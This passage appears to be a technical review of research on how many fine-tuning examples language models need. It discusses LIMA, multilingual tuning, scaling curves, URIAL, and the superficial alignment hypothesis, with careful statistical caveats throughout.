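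However, Harada and colleagues found little support for *LIMA* on curation. The *LIMA* set gave no substantial gain over 1,000 random examples from Alpaca or from UltraChat, another general set. The perplexity of the training data under the base model was a better predictor, with larger gains from sets to which the model already assigned high probability. This suggests that carefully written examples help less if they are far from what the model would produce. Both results can hold, because Harada and colleagues used base models about a ninth the size of Zhou and colleagues' main model and tested mostly on benchmarks rather than human preferences.

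Adding examples can also make a model worse. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral models fine-tuned on a selected tenth of an instruction dataset beat models fine-tuned on all of it in nearly every evaluation. So when performance levels off as examples are added, some of the new examples may be helping while others hurt.

### Behaviours that a few dozen examples improve

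The *LIMA* training set contains no conversations with more than one exchange. In ten test conversations, the model trained on it failed on 15 of 42 turns. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 dialogues to the set, retrained from the base model and repeated the conversations with the same opening prompts. The new model failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45% to 76%. Ten conversations are a small test, but chance alone can't explain such a large fall in failures.

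The model also did poorly on requests that specify the parts of an answer. After the team added six examples of such requests, it wrote a marketing plan with every section the prompt listed, although no training example was a marketing plan. Zhou and colleagues present only two such answers, which don't establish how reliably the model follows these requests. Refusing dangerous requests was harder to teach. With 13 refusals in the training set, the model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It tended to miss the intent when it was implicit.

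Models have also needed few examples to answer well in other languages. Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a multilingual model from Google, on 4,640 pairs that included the *LIMA* set. They machine-translated the pairs into 11 other languages. When they replaced 40 of the English pairs with pairs spread over those languages, fewer than four per language, answers improved markedly on average across the 11. In a second experiment, the non-English pairs covered only five languages, and answers also improved in six languages absent from the fine-tuning set.

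A larger PaLM 2 model judged the answers by comparing them with those of a model fine-tuned entirely on the language in question. The improvement was in the quality of the answers, since PaLM 2 almost always replied in the language of the prompt even without fine-tuning examples in that language. Shaham and colleagues checked 240 answers from models fine-tuned on a single language and prompted in another, and 239 were in the language of the prompt.

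Llama 2 did need some examples in languages other than English, perhaps because more than 90% of its pre-training text was English. In *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 English conversations, then replaced 200 of them at a time with conversations in a new language. GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the answers to 300 prompts for helpfulness, and any answer in the wrong language received the lowest grade. Grades rose sharply with the first added language and levelled off with the second.

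Llama 2's answers improved about as much in languages outside the fine-tuning set as in those in it, provided that its pre-training text included enough of those languages. Its answers in Greek, Hindi and Icelandic, which are rare in that text, looked convincing at first but were mostly nonsense. A few hundred examples could make the model use a language it had learned in pre-training, but could not teach it the language. Kew and colleagues also found that the added languages mattered less for highly structured tasks, such as classification, than for chat.

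### Number or share

These experiments do not show whether the result depends on the number of new examples or on their share of the training set. Both language studies kept the total fixed, so each added example also raised the share. The 40 multilingual examples made up 0.9% of Shaham and colleagues' set, and each block of 200 made up 6% of Kew and colleagues'. The 30 dialogues made up 3% of the set that contained them. The experiments therefore do not show that 40 examples would still be enough in a set of 100,000.

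The number of examples needed depends partly on how developers set the length of training. Shaham and colleagues allowed 2,000 updates of 128 examples each, or 256,000 examples counting repeats. Over a full run, the 40 multilingual examples would come up about 2,200 times, or 55 times each. In a set of 100,000 pairs with the same number of updates, those 40 would come up only about 100 times. If developers fix the number of epochs instead, each example comes up the same number of times whatever the size of the set.

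In Jermyn's toy networks, the number of occurrences mattered more than their share of the training set. In a language model, however, the other examples can teach a competing habit. If 3,000 English conversations teach Llama 2 to answer in English, it may need more counterexamples as the number of English conversations grows. To separate the two effects, one could keep the 40 examples fixed and vary the number of English conversations, first at a constant number of epochs and then at a constant number of updates.

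### Format, skill and the choice of test

Chat quality combines many things, and format is one of the easiest to learn. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, separated it from skill by fine-tuning base models on one task at a time. They used Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models, sets that grew from 100 examples to as many as 10,000, and three epochs for each. Accuracy followed a power law,

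accuracy ≈ a × D^(1/b)

where D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. For Llama 3 8B, the fitted curves give these values:

| Task | Accuracy at 100 examples | Accuracy at 1,000 examples | Relative gain from doubling the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 36% | 48% | 9% |
| Questions that need two facts | 21% | 28% | 9% |
| Instructions, trained on prompts with many constraints | 46% | 56% | 6% |
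| Instructions, trained on general prompts | 38% | 43% | 3% |
| Programming | 33% | 36% | 3% |

The curves never level off, but they cannot hold indefinitely, since the one for mathematics would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples. The fit is also loose in places. On a test of only 100 questions that need two facts, Raghavendra and colleagues measured 36% accuracy after 1,000 examples, well above the curve. The choice of base model often matters more than the amount of data. By the fitted curves, Llama 3 8B does better at mathematics after 100 examples than Llama 2 7B does after 7,500.

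OpenAI's GPT-4o then sorted the Llama 3 models' wrong answers by type of error. The models had to follow the fixed layout of the training answers, posing smaller questions, answering each one and stating the result. Formatting errors fell quickly with the first 100 examples and then changed little, while reasoning errors kept falling with 1,000 examples and with the full set. The smallest set had 100 examples, so the models may have needed fewer to learn the layout.

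The same team also showed that the number of examples a model appears to need can depend heavily on the test. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the *LIMA* set and another on 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The *LIMA* copy solved 14.7% of new problems and the mathematics copy 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, given Zhou and colleagues' judging prompt, preferred the *LIMA* copy's answers in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics copy's in 0.24%. A preference test would therefore make 1,000 general examples look like plenty for mathematics, even though they are far too few for accuracy.

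The judge was less misleading on questions that need two facts, where it preferred the specialised copy by 57% to 20%, in line with that copy's higher accuracy. In mathematics, it probably favoured fuller, chatbot-like answers over the terse ones that models learn from GSM8K. A similar bias may affect the flat curve for Stack Exchange. Zhou and colleagues told ChatGPT to give the top grade only to answers organised with headings, bullet points or numbered lists. Once a model had learned this layout, more data could make its answers more accurate without raising the grade much.

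Harada and colleagues found that accuracy did not always rise when they increased the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 examples. This is probably because they tested on 12 benchmarks, most of which had little to do with any one training set. Training on 20 times as many general conversations, for example, may not improve a model's mathematics. Raghavendra and colleagues, by contrast, tested each model on the skill it had trained on.

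Even when the test matches the training task, gains can slow at very different training-set sizes. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), Qwen3-8B learned to extract what texts share and where they disagree, and made most of its gain with the first 10% to 25% of the training data. In *OmniCap-IF* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model learned to write video captions that obey stated constraints. Its overall score rose from 49% to 69% with 20,000 examples, and further examples, up to 54,000, brought progressively smaller gains.

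### Examples before reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning can teach only the format if a later stage, such as reinforcement learning, teaches the skill. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) first fine-tuned copies of OLMo-2-1B, a small open base model, on different sets of examples. They then used GSM8K both to train the copies with reinforcement learning and to test them. The smallest fine-tuning sets contained eight three-line sums, which showed the model where to put its reasoning and its result. In some of these sets, all the numbers were random, so the sums were wrong.

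| Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning | Problems solved in at least one of two attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 35.0% |
| Thousands of full, correct solutions | 60.7% |
| 8 correct sums | 60.9% |
| 8 sums with random numbers | 69.3% |

Wrong sums have no obvious advantage over correct ones, so the eight-point gap between the last two rows is probably mostly variation between runs. The gap between these rows and the first is much larger. Sets of up to 256 sums, right or wrong, also did better than full solutions in nearly every case. Misra and colleagues then deliberately added errors to the full solutions. When every solution contained an error, accuracy after fine-tuning fell from 44% to 14%, but reinforcement learning still raised it to about 60%.

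The eight examples supplied a layout in which the model could begin to earn rewards, but they did not replace the thousands of solutions as a source of skill. Reinforcement learning still ran for 40,000 steps on 7,473 problems, with eight sampled answers at each step. The experiment covers one small model and one type of problem, and a harder task might need examples that show more than the layout.

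### Competition mathematics from about 1,000 examples

Two papers from early 2025 seem to contradict the slow rise in mathematical skill. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 difficult questions, each with a long chain of reasoning written by Google's Gemini. Their main test was the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. Accuracy rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when they also made the model reason for longer before answering. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same starting model on 817 problems and also reached 57%. They measured the starting model at 16.5%, ten points lower than in *s1*, which shows how much the test procedure can affect scores on so few problems.

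Muennighoff and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on all 59,000 questions from which they had selected the 1,000. The resulting model solved 53% of the AIME problems, one problem more than with the selected set. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better, so the result is consistent with either a plateau or a large gain. On MATH500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, the interval is only about two and a half points either way, but both models scored about 93%, which left little room for improvement.

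The results also depended heavily on which examples were selected. A model trained on 1,000 random questions from the same pool scored 37% on the AIME. To choose its 1,000, the team had two models attempt the questions, removed those that either could solve, and sampled the rest across 50 subjects with a preference for long reasoning. Ye and colleagues started from tens of millions of problems. The final count therefore understates how much data it takes to build such a set, and it is not the number a developer would need if collecting examples at random.

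Ye and colleagues compared their 817 problems with two much larger sets. Fine-tuning on 114,000 examples from OpenThoughts, a set with solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, gave 50% accuracy on the AIME. Fine-tuning on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath gave 6.5%, which is lower than the starting model's accuracy. Because the sets differ in both problems and solutions, the comparison shows that content can outweigh a hundredfold difference in number. It doesn't show that more examples of the same quality would be useless. *s1* lists a model that reached 73% on the AIME after DeepSeek fine-tuned it on 800,000 examples. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples could achieve as much.

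Ye and colleagues propose an "elicitation threshold", meaning that the number of examples needed depends on what the model learned in pre-training and how well the examples demonstrate using that knowledge, rather than on the difficulty of the task. Their best evidence is a comparison of starting models. Trained on the same 817 problems, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size and architecture, scored only 10% on the AIME. This supports the role of pre-training, but the comparison held the number of examples fixed, so it does not show where a threshold lies.

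Their developer had also already instruction-tuned both starting models, so the 817 and 1,000 examples were added to that earlier data, whereas Raghavendra and colleagues started from base models. The small sets may have taught the models to reason at length and check the result, which is closer to learning a format than to learning new mathematics. If so, the fast gains on the AIME do not conflict with the slow gains on GSM8K.

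### Predicting the number for a task

Developers would like to know how many examples a task needs before they pay for them. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tried to predict this from 32 labelled examples. They first measured it directly on 30 tasks, mostly classification and multiple choice, by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on seven set sizes from 50 to 5,000 examples. They rescaled accuracy so that 0 is the score without fine-tuning and 1 is human level, or the model's best score if that was higher. Their measure of data efficiency is the area under the curve of rescaled accuracy against set size, with set size on a logarithmic axis. An area near 1 means a few examples were enough.

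The prediction rests on whether the examples pull the model in the same direction. An example's gradient is the list of changes to the parameters that would most quickly reduce the loss on that example. If two gradients point the same way, learning from one example also helps with the other. If they conflict, the model has to learn more separate things and should need more data. The procedure has five steps:

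1. Run the model on up to 2,500 unlabelled examples and keep the 10% on which it is least confident, meaning that it gives its own answers the lowest probabilities.
2. Label 32 of these and compute the gradient for each.
3. Take the cosine similarity of every pair of gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The median over all pairs is the score.
4. Convert the score s into a predicted area A with a straight line fitted on other tasks. For this model, A = 0.31 + 0.545 × s.
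5. Draw the curve n^p with p = (1 − A)/A, which has exactly that area. Here n is the position on the logarithmic axis, from 0 to 1.

The average score over the 30 tasks was 0.21, which gives an area of 0.42. If the axis starts at one example, the curve reaches 80% of the possible gain at about 1,400 examples. The mean error in the area was 0.086, and an error of that size in either direction would move the 1,400 estimate to roughly 850 or 2,000. When Je and Raffel chose the examples without regard to confidence, the mean error was 0.124. With 8 or 16 labelled examples, the method was less accurate but still predicted better than chance.

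With this method, a developer aiming for 80% of the gain would label about 750 more examples than needed on average, compared with 3,200 more if they labelled 5,000 from the start. At a target of 95%, the method saves much less, with about 1,100 unneeded examples instead of 1,700. The method assumes that the model gets close to its ceiling within 5,000 examples. The method did poorly on two broad exam benchmarks, where the model stayed below about 75% of human level even after 10,000. The straight line in step 4 has to be refitted for each model family, which requires fine-tuning on many tasks first. Most of the tests measured success on new inputs for a known task, so the method does not yet predict how many pairs would make a base model follow instructions in general.

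### A threshold or a slope

For format and language, the first few examples make most of the difference. But the studies leave a gap exactly where a threshold would be:

| Behaviour | Model | Sizes tested on either side of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with specified parts | LLaMA 65B | 0 and 6 |
| Layout for reinforcement learning | OLMo-2-1B | 0 and 8 |
| Conversation over several turns | LLaMA 65B | 0 and 30 |
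| Better answers in other languages | PaLM 2-S | 0 and 40 |
| Layout of mathematical solutions | Llama 3 8B | 0 and 100 |
| Replying in the user's language | Llama 2 7B | 0 and 200 |

Any of these behaviours could have appeared suddenly at some number of examples in between, or improved steadily with each example. The model trained without dialogues already handled 27 of 42 turns, so conversational ability, at least, did not appear all at once. The results support early saturation, a weaker claim than the existence of a critical data size.

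For mathematical skill and questions that need several facts, each doubling of the data brings a similar relative gain, and no size between 100 and several thousand examples stands out as a threshold. For general chat, the grades were flat over the whole range that Zhou and colleagues tested, so any threshold must lie below that range.

Some of Je and Raffel's classification tasks are the best candidates for a threshold. On these, accuracy hardly changed with small training sets and then rose steeply, while on others it jumped with the first 50 examples. But the bend is hard to interpret because the results are plotted on a logarithmic axis, where a steady gain also looks flat at first and then steep. A model that gained the same amount from every example up to 1,000 would have 5% of the total gain at 50 examples, 10% at 100 and 50% at 500. To tell a threshold from a steady gain, researchers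 would need closely spaced training set sizes around the bend and several runs at each.

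## Whether the examples teach the behaviour or bring out one already there

The success of small training sets can look like proof that language models generalise from very little data. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The base model does not follow instructions.
2. The examples are too few to specify what following an instruction means.
3. After training on them, the model follows instructions that were not in the set.
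4. So the model generalised from a few examples.

The conclusion could mean only that training on a few examples changed how the model responds to many new requests. A stronger reading is that the model worked out the rule "do what the instruction asks" from the examples. That reading is hard to reconcile with the second step, because if the examples fit many rules, something else must have picked out this one. The obvious candidate is pre-training, and the examples may only select a behaviour the model already had, which takes little data. Selecting one of a thousand equally likely behaviours takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits of information.

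### Base models with a suitable prompt

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tried to make base models answer requests instead of continuing them, without changing any weights. Their method, URIAL, places the same 1,011 tokens of text in front of every request. The text contains a general description of a helpful and honest assistant, followed by three example exchanges. The example answers restate the question, go through the details, often as a list, and end with a summary. One responds to a user who wants to torture a friend over stolen money by offering constructive suggestions instead.

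GPT-4 graded the answers to 800 ordinary requests on five qualities, and ChatGPT graded the answers to 200 harmful requests for safety. Llama 2 7B averaged 2.90 out of 5 with only a plain template around the request and 4.33 with URIAL, close to the 4.47 of Meta's chat version. Safety accounts for part of the rise, but the grade for helpfulness also rose from 3.05 to 4.22.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, repeated the comparison on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. URIAL did less well there, especially with newer models:

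| Base model | URIAL, Lin and colleagues' test (out of 5) | Developer's tuned version, same test | URIAL, MT-Bench (out of 10) | Developer's tuned version, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.33 | 4.47 | 4.83 | 6.53 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 4.63 | 4.44 | 6.67 | 6.85 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.74 | 4.67 | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Llama 3 8B | – | – | 5.75 | 7.86 |
| Llama 3 70B | – | – | 6.40 | 8.74 |

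Much of the shortfall comes from the second turn, which URIAL's three examples do not demonstrate. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn grade rose from 5.31 to 6.44. The developers' versions also had far more training than a few examples can match. For a fairer comparison, Zhao and colleagues put between 3 and 4,000 examples in the prompt and fine-tuned on the same examples. With high-quality examples, the two methods got almost identical first-turn grades, but fine-tuning was clearly better on the second turn.

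URIAL still supplies three examples, so the model could be learning the behaviour from them rather than showing that it was already there. Zhao and colleagues' runs without any examples count against this. A model normally picks its next token at random, according to the probabilities it assigns. Zhao and colleagues instead had the Mistral 7B v0.2 base model always take the most probable token, with a penalty for repetition, and it scored about 6.5 on the first turn with no examples. URIAL raised this only to 7.0, and the developer's tuned version scored 8.1. Some of base models' apparent inability to follow instructions therefore comes from how researchers sample text from them.

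Base models still don't reliably follow a bare instruction, so *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gave its base models three worked examples before most test questions. The first step of the argument is correct if it means that base models don't follow instructions reliably by default, but not if it means that they lack the ability.

### Instructions in the pre-training text

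Ordinary web text already contains many questions with answers, for example on Stack Exchange. Developers now also add instruction data to pre-training data. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) lists instruction-tuning datasets from human annotators among its pre-training sources. *UltraBERT* (2026) describes a model that fills in missing words. Instruction data made up 2.5% of its 2-trillion-token pre-training run, or about 50 billion tokens. The model could then follow instructions to some extent without fine-tuning or examples in the prompt.

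*Olmo 3* (2025) details the training data of an open model. The second stage of its pre-training used 100 billion tokens, including 5.0 billion from the FLAN collection and 1.1 billion from Tulu 3's fine-tuning set. Those two sources make up about 16 million documents and have about 8,000 times as many tokens as the *LIMA* set. At least another 6.5 billion tokens were synthetic reasoning traces. A developer who fine-tunes this base model on 1,000 pairs is adding them to millions of similar ones it has already been trained on.

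Most developers publish less, so outsiders often cannot tell what a base model was trained on. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral may have been trained on the output of other language models. It compares davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, to steel made before the first nuclear tests, which physicists value because it is free of fallout. Experiments on what fine-tuning teaches also need a base model that was not trained on other models' output.

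### Training without instructions

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed the instructions from the *LIMA* set and trained Llama 2 7B and OLMo-7B-Feb2024 on the responses alone. OLMo's developers had not intentionally put any instruction data into its pre-training. A model can learn from such a set what good responses look like, but not which response belongs to which instruction.

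A language model then compared the answers with those from the same base models after ordinary instruction tuning on *LIMA*, with a correction for length. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality, and reasonable answers generally score above 10%. Llama 2 won 43.3% of comparisons after training on responses alone, and 2.4% without any tuning. For OLMo, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%.

Responses sometimes restate the question, which could have revealed the missing instructions. Slightly fewer than 10% of the *LIMA* responses begin this way, and OLMo's win rate hardly changed when the team removed the restatements. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, found much the same with four newer base models and three training sets. They also added refusals to the training responses, without the requests that had prompted them. The models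 then refused harmful requests almost as often as models trained on the full request-response pairs.

Hewitt and colleagues tested whether the base models could already match responses to instructions. They counted how often a model satisfied

p(response | instruction) > p(other response | instruction)

where the other response came from a random different pair. Chance would give 50%. Llama 2 managed 80.4% before fine-tuning and 77.4% after it, and OLMo about 74% both times. The base models thus preferred the right response to a wrong one but gave still more probability to text that was not a response at all. Suppose, for illustration, that a base model assigns 90% to another question, 1% to the right answer and 0.1% to a wrong one. If training makes every answer a thousand times more probable relative to the question, the right answer ends up with about 84%, although training has done nothing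 to favour it over the wrong one.

On this account, fine-tuning would still have to teach what good responses look like in general. Hewitt and colleagues therefore trained the models on one narrow task at a time, with responses that would be wrong for nearly any other request:

| Training set | Examples | Win rate, Llama 2 7B | Win rate, OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
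| School mathematics | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems from titles | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes from names of dishes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games from player ratings | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

When asked how the US states got their names, the model trained on poems gave an ordinary prose answer. The model trained on mathematics kept the layout of its training answers for similar problems. On other prompts it mostly answered normally, apart from ending with four hash signs and a number, as its training examples did. Only the chess model kept to its task, answering almost every prompt with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is partly because chess games begin in so few ways.

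In the last experiment, they did no training at all. They wrote three rules that assign a score to each possible next token, converted the scores into probabilities, and combined them with Llama 2's own:

p(token | text) = p_base(token | text) × p_rules(token | text) / Z

Here Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The first rule makes the response more likely to end as it gets longer, the second raises or lowers the probability of 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts, and the third penalises tokens already in the response. With these rules the base model won 24.4% of comparisons. Removing any one of them cut this to between 10% and 16%.

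Hewitt and colleagues chose the rules by hand and adjusted them on practice prompts, so the rules contain some human knowledge of what a good answer looks like. But they contain nothing about how an answer should depend on the instruction, so that must have come from the base model. A 24% win rate is still well short of ordinary instruction tuning, and the researchers consider only one of the three answers they print really good.

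### How closely tuned models follow the instruction

A judge may prefer a fluent answer on the right topic even if it ignores half of the request. Tests that check each requirement separately show more benefit from training on instructions paired with responses. In An and colleagues' experiments with Alpaca data, Llama 3.1 8B met 77% of the requirements in detailed prompts after training on pairs and 69% after training on responses alone. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 79% and 74%. When one prompt asked for exam questions with keywords in brackets after each, the model trained on responses alone put the keywords before the questions.

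Strict instruction following may also need more examples. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* found that models trained on carefully selected subsets beat those trained on the full dataset on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but did worse on IFEval. The paper attributes the lower IFEval scores to small subsets containing fewer kinds of constraint.

Some improvements on unseen tasks involve little instruction following. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) trained T5, a Google model with 770 million parameters, on 756 tasks and tested it on 119 others. Each prompt contained a definition of the task, two solved examples and a new input. In a stripped version, they reduced the definition to a list of permitted labels for classification tasks and removed it for writing tasks. Models trained and tested with stripped definitions did almost as well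 as models trained and tested with full ones. In another experiment, they gave the solved examples in the training prompts wrong answers in the right format. This made almost no difference with up to 50 training examples per task, and only a slight difference with 200.

Kung and Peng found that training on one example per task, fewer examples in total than *LIMA* contains, raised accuracy on unseen classification tasks from 13% to 43%. Guessing at random among the permitted labels gives almost the same accuracy, 42.6%. The share of answers that were permitted labels rose from 27% to 97%, so the model may have learned little more than to pick one of the options. With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52%, which random guessing cannot explain.

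The stripped prompts still contained two correct examples, from which a model could infer the task without a definition, so the result does not show that the model ignored the prompt. Kung and Peng also tested a LLaMA model tuned on the more varied Alpaca instructions. When they removed the definitions from its test prompts, its score on writing tasks fell from 44.4 to 34.8, so it had been using them. They add that pre-trained models may already have some understanding of instructions, but their experiments did not test this.

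### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The superficial alignment hypothesis would explain such results. As Zhou and colleagues first stated it, a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", and alignment (here, fine-tuning a model to act as an assistant) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) sorts the arguments for this hypothesis into three kinds. Some are based on how few examples a model needs, some on how few parameters have to change, and some on methods such as URIAL that change no parameters. A task could need few examples but large changes to the weights.

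Lin and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by comparing tuned and base models token by token. They generated an answer with the tuned model, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the tuned model's next token. For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, the base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens were mostly words such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot", while facts tended to appear where the two models' predictions agreed.

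This comparison overstates how similar the two models are, because the base model was always given the tuned model's earlier words, and continuing an answer that has begun well is ordinary text prediction. Hewitt and colleagues add that a weak chess program might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, yet finding and correcting the other 5% could still be very complicated. Their three rules are better evidence that the change from base to tuned model can be simple, at least if the standard for chat is modest.

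Evidence from inside the models is also mixed. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal states of OLMo 2 32B before and after fine-tuning. Their similarity, on a scale with a maximum of 1, stayed above 0.98 for roughly the first 56 layers and fell to about 0.94 at the end, as one would expect if fine-tuning mainly changed the output style. But a model with an adapter on only its middle layers solved 37.5% of school mathematics problems, compared with 28% with an adapter on all layers. The layers that normally change least may therefore be the most useful to train for a skill.

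Critics object to the hypothesis's wording as well as its predictions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* argues that nobody had defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "subdistribution of formats". Raghavendra and colleagues call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". The steady gains they measured in mathematics count against it if having a capability means that a few examples are enough to reach full performance, but not if it means only that pre-training made the skill easier to learn. The *Operationalising* paper instead defines the hypothesis through the length of the shortest program that adapts a model to a task.

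Lin and colleagues accept that mathematics, coding and interactive agents may still need fine-tuning. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) supports dividing tasks this way. It isolated the superficial part of alignment's changes and added only that part to base models. This was enough for safety and for removing toxic language, but the models still fell short of the aligned ones on school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

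Fine-tuning can also make a model less accurate, which would be odd if it only selected a format. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) compared full fine-tuning with adapters on Llama 2 and other base models. Models with an adapter mostly learned how to begin a response and took the rest from pre-training. Their grades did not improve when the training set grew 52-fold or 326-fold. Full fine-tuning changed words throughout the response, and the answers were less factual.

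Many of the errors came from the fine-tuning set. When asked about the largest and shortest words in English, one fully fine-tuned model borrowed from training examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. Human evaluators examined 1,000 incorrect or unhelpful phrases from fully fine-tuned models and linked 87% of them to training examples about similar concepts. They linked only 14% of 500 such phrases from models tuned with adapters.

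Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless regard their adapter results as support for the hypothesis, since the best answers came from knowledge the models already had. This supports the claim that useful knowledge is present before fine-tuning, but not the claim that fine-tuning only teaches format. The difference between adapters and full fine-tuning may also be smaller than their results suggest, because they used the same learning rate for both and adapters usually need a higher one. Adapters do not always preserve accuracy, either. After An and colleagues trained an adapter for Llama 3.1 8B on Alpaca pairs, the model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 55.7% to 51.0%.

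### What a cleaner test needs

To show that a small training set taught a rule, an experiment would need test tasks that the model could not have learned in pre-training. Searching trillions of tokens for earlier examples of each task is impractical, but researchers can invent tasks or reverse familiar ones. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) pairs the usual instruction for a task with one that changes the task in a well-defined way, and counts how often models fail to comply. Such a test might ask a model to label favourable reviews as negative. A model that recognised the task and labelled them positive as usual would fail.

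The fine-tuned model should also be compared with the base model given a good prompt and well-chosen sampling settings. Without this baseline, any improvement that URIAL or a lower temperature would have achieved is attributed to fine-tuning.

Training on responses alone and training on mismatched pairs are both useful controls, but they test different things. Zhao and colleagues tested the prompt versions of both, using URIAL's three examples with Mistral 7B v0.2. The model scored 6.94 with the answers alone, about the same as the 6.99 it scored with the full examples. When each answer was paired with the wrong question, the score fell to 5.04, well below the 6.52 it scored without examples. Leaving out the questions doesn't interfere with the model's own way of matching answers to questions, but mismatching them does. The pairing therefore affects the model's responses when it is present,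 although the model doesn't need it.

It also matters whether the training examples could have taught the model to use the instruction. If a passage comes with a short factual answer, the instruction could have been to answer a question or to summarise the passage. Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh (2026), in *Task-Specificity Score*, measure this for an instruction I, an input X and a response Y. A language model writes K other plausible instructions for the same input without seeing the response, and the score is

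TSS = log p(Y | I, X) − log [ (1/K) × Σₖ p(Y | Iₖ, X) ]

If the response has a probability of 2⁻²⁰ under the real instruction and averages 2⁻³⁰ under the others, the score with base-2 logarithms is 10 bits. A score near zero means the response would fit the other instructions about as well. The score estimates how much information the instruction gives about the response beyond what the input gives. It depends on the model that computes the probabilities and on how plausible the alternative instructions are.

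Kadasi and colleagues used the score, and a refined version with harder alternatives, to choose training examples for three small models. With 5% of the data, the best method beat random selection in eight of nine settings, by an average of 0.7 points on the sum of four benchmark scores. This is weak evidence, because they picked the best of seven methods after seeing the results, and random selection was one of the seven. The benchmarks also mainly test knowledge and reasoning, so they cannot show whether high-scoring examples make a model follow instructions more closely. One could test this by training one model on high-scoring examples and another on the same number of low-scoring examples, then giving both reversed instructions.

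Until someone runs such tests, the success of 1,000 pairs supports only the weak reading of the argument, that a pre-trained model can adapt to a wide range of requests from few examples. It does not by itself show that those examples determined the rule, since training on 571 poems also made Llama 2 answer general questions. The number of examples was not decisive either, because training on 1,000 chess games left the model no better at this than before.

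## Counting examples, tokens and distinct instructions

Counts of examples and tokens can rank the same fine-tuning sets in opposite orders. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, give average lengths for 13 instruction sets. Multiplying these by the number of examples gives the following sizes, relative to *LIMA*:

| Training set | Examples | Response text | Instructions and responses |
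|---|---|---|---|
| *LIMA* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Less MMLU Chat | 13 | 0.24 | 6.1 |
| Science Literature | 7.3 | 0.77 | 18 |
| Alpaca | 50 | 5.2 | 6.6 |

Less MMLU Chat, a selection of examples with very short answers, has 13 times as many examples as *LIMA* but a quarter as much response text. Its instructions and responses together contain six times as much text as *LIMA*'s.

### Whether instruction tokens count

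Shi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on seven training sets, with and without the usual mask on the instructions. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers with DaVinci003's. Removing the mask raised the win rate from 4.4% to 9.8% with Less MMLU Chat, but left it at 33% with LIMA.

Token counts explain part of this. Removing the mask multiplies the text in the loss by 27 for Less MMLU Chat, but by only 1.09 for *LIMA*. Yet the unmasked Less MMLU Chat had a win rate less than a third of *LIMA*'s, even though it had six times as much text in its loss. Tokens from exam-style questions evidently improve a chatbot less than tokens from good answers do.

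Shi and colleagues think the unmasked loss helps because it reduces overfitting. Training on *LIMA* without the mask gave a higher average loss on the training responses (1.45, against 1.37 with the mask) but a lower loss on responses from another set (1.17, against 1.32). The benefit was also largest for small training sets. If they are right, instruction tokens slow the memorising of responses, and it would be a mistake to count them as extra response data.

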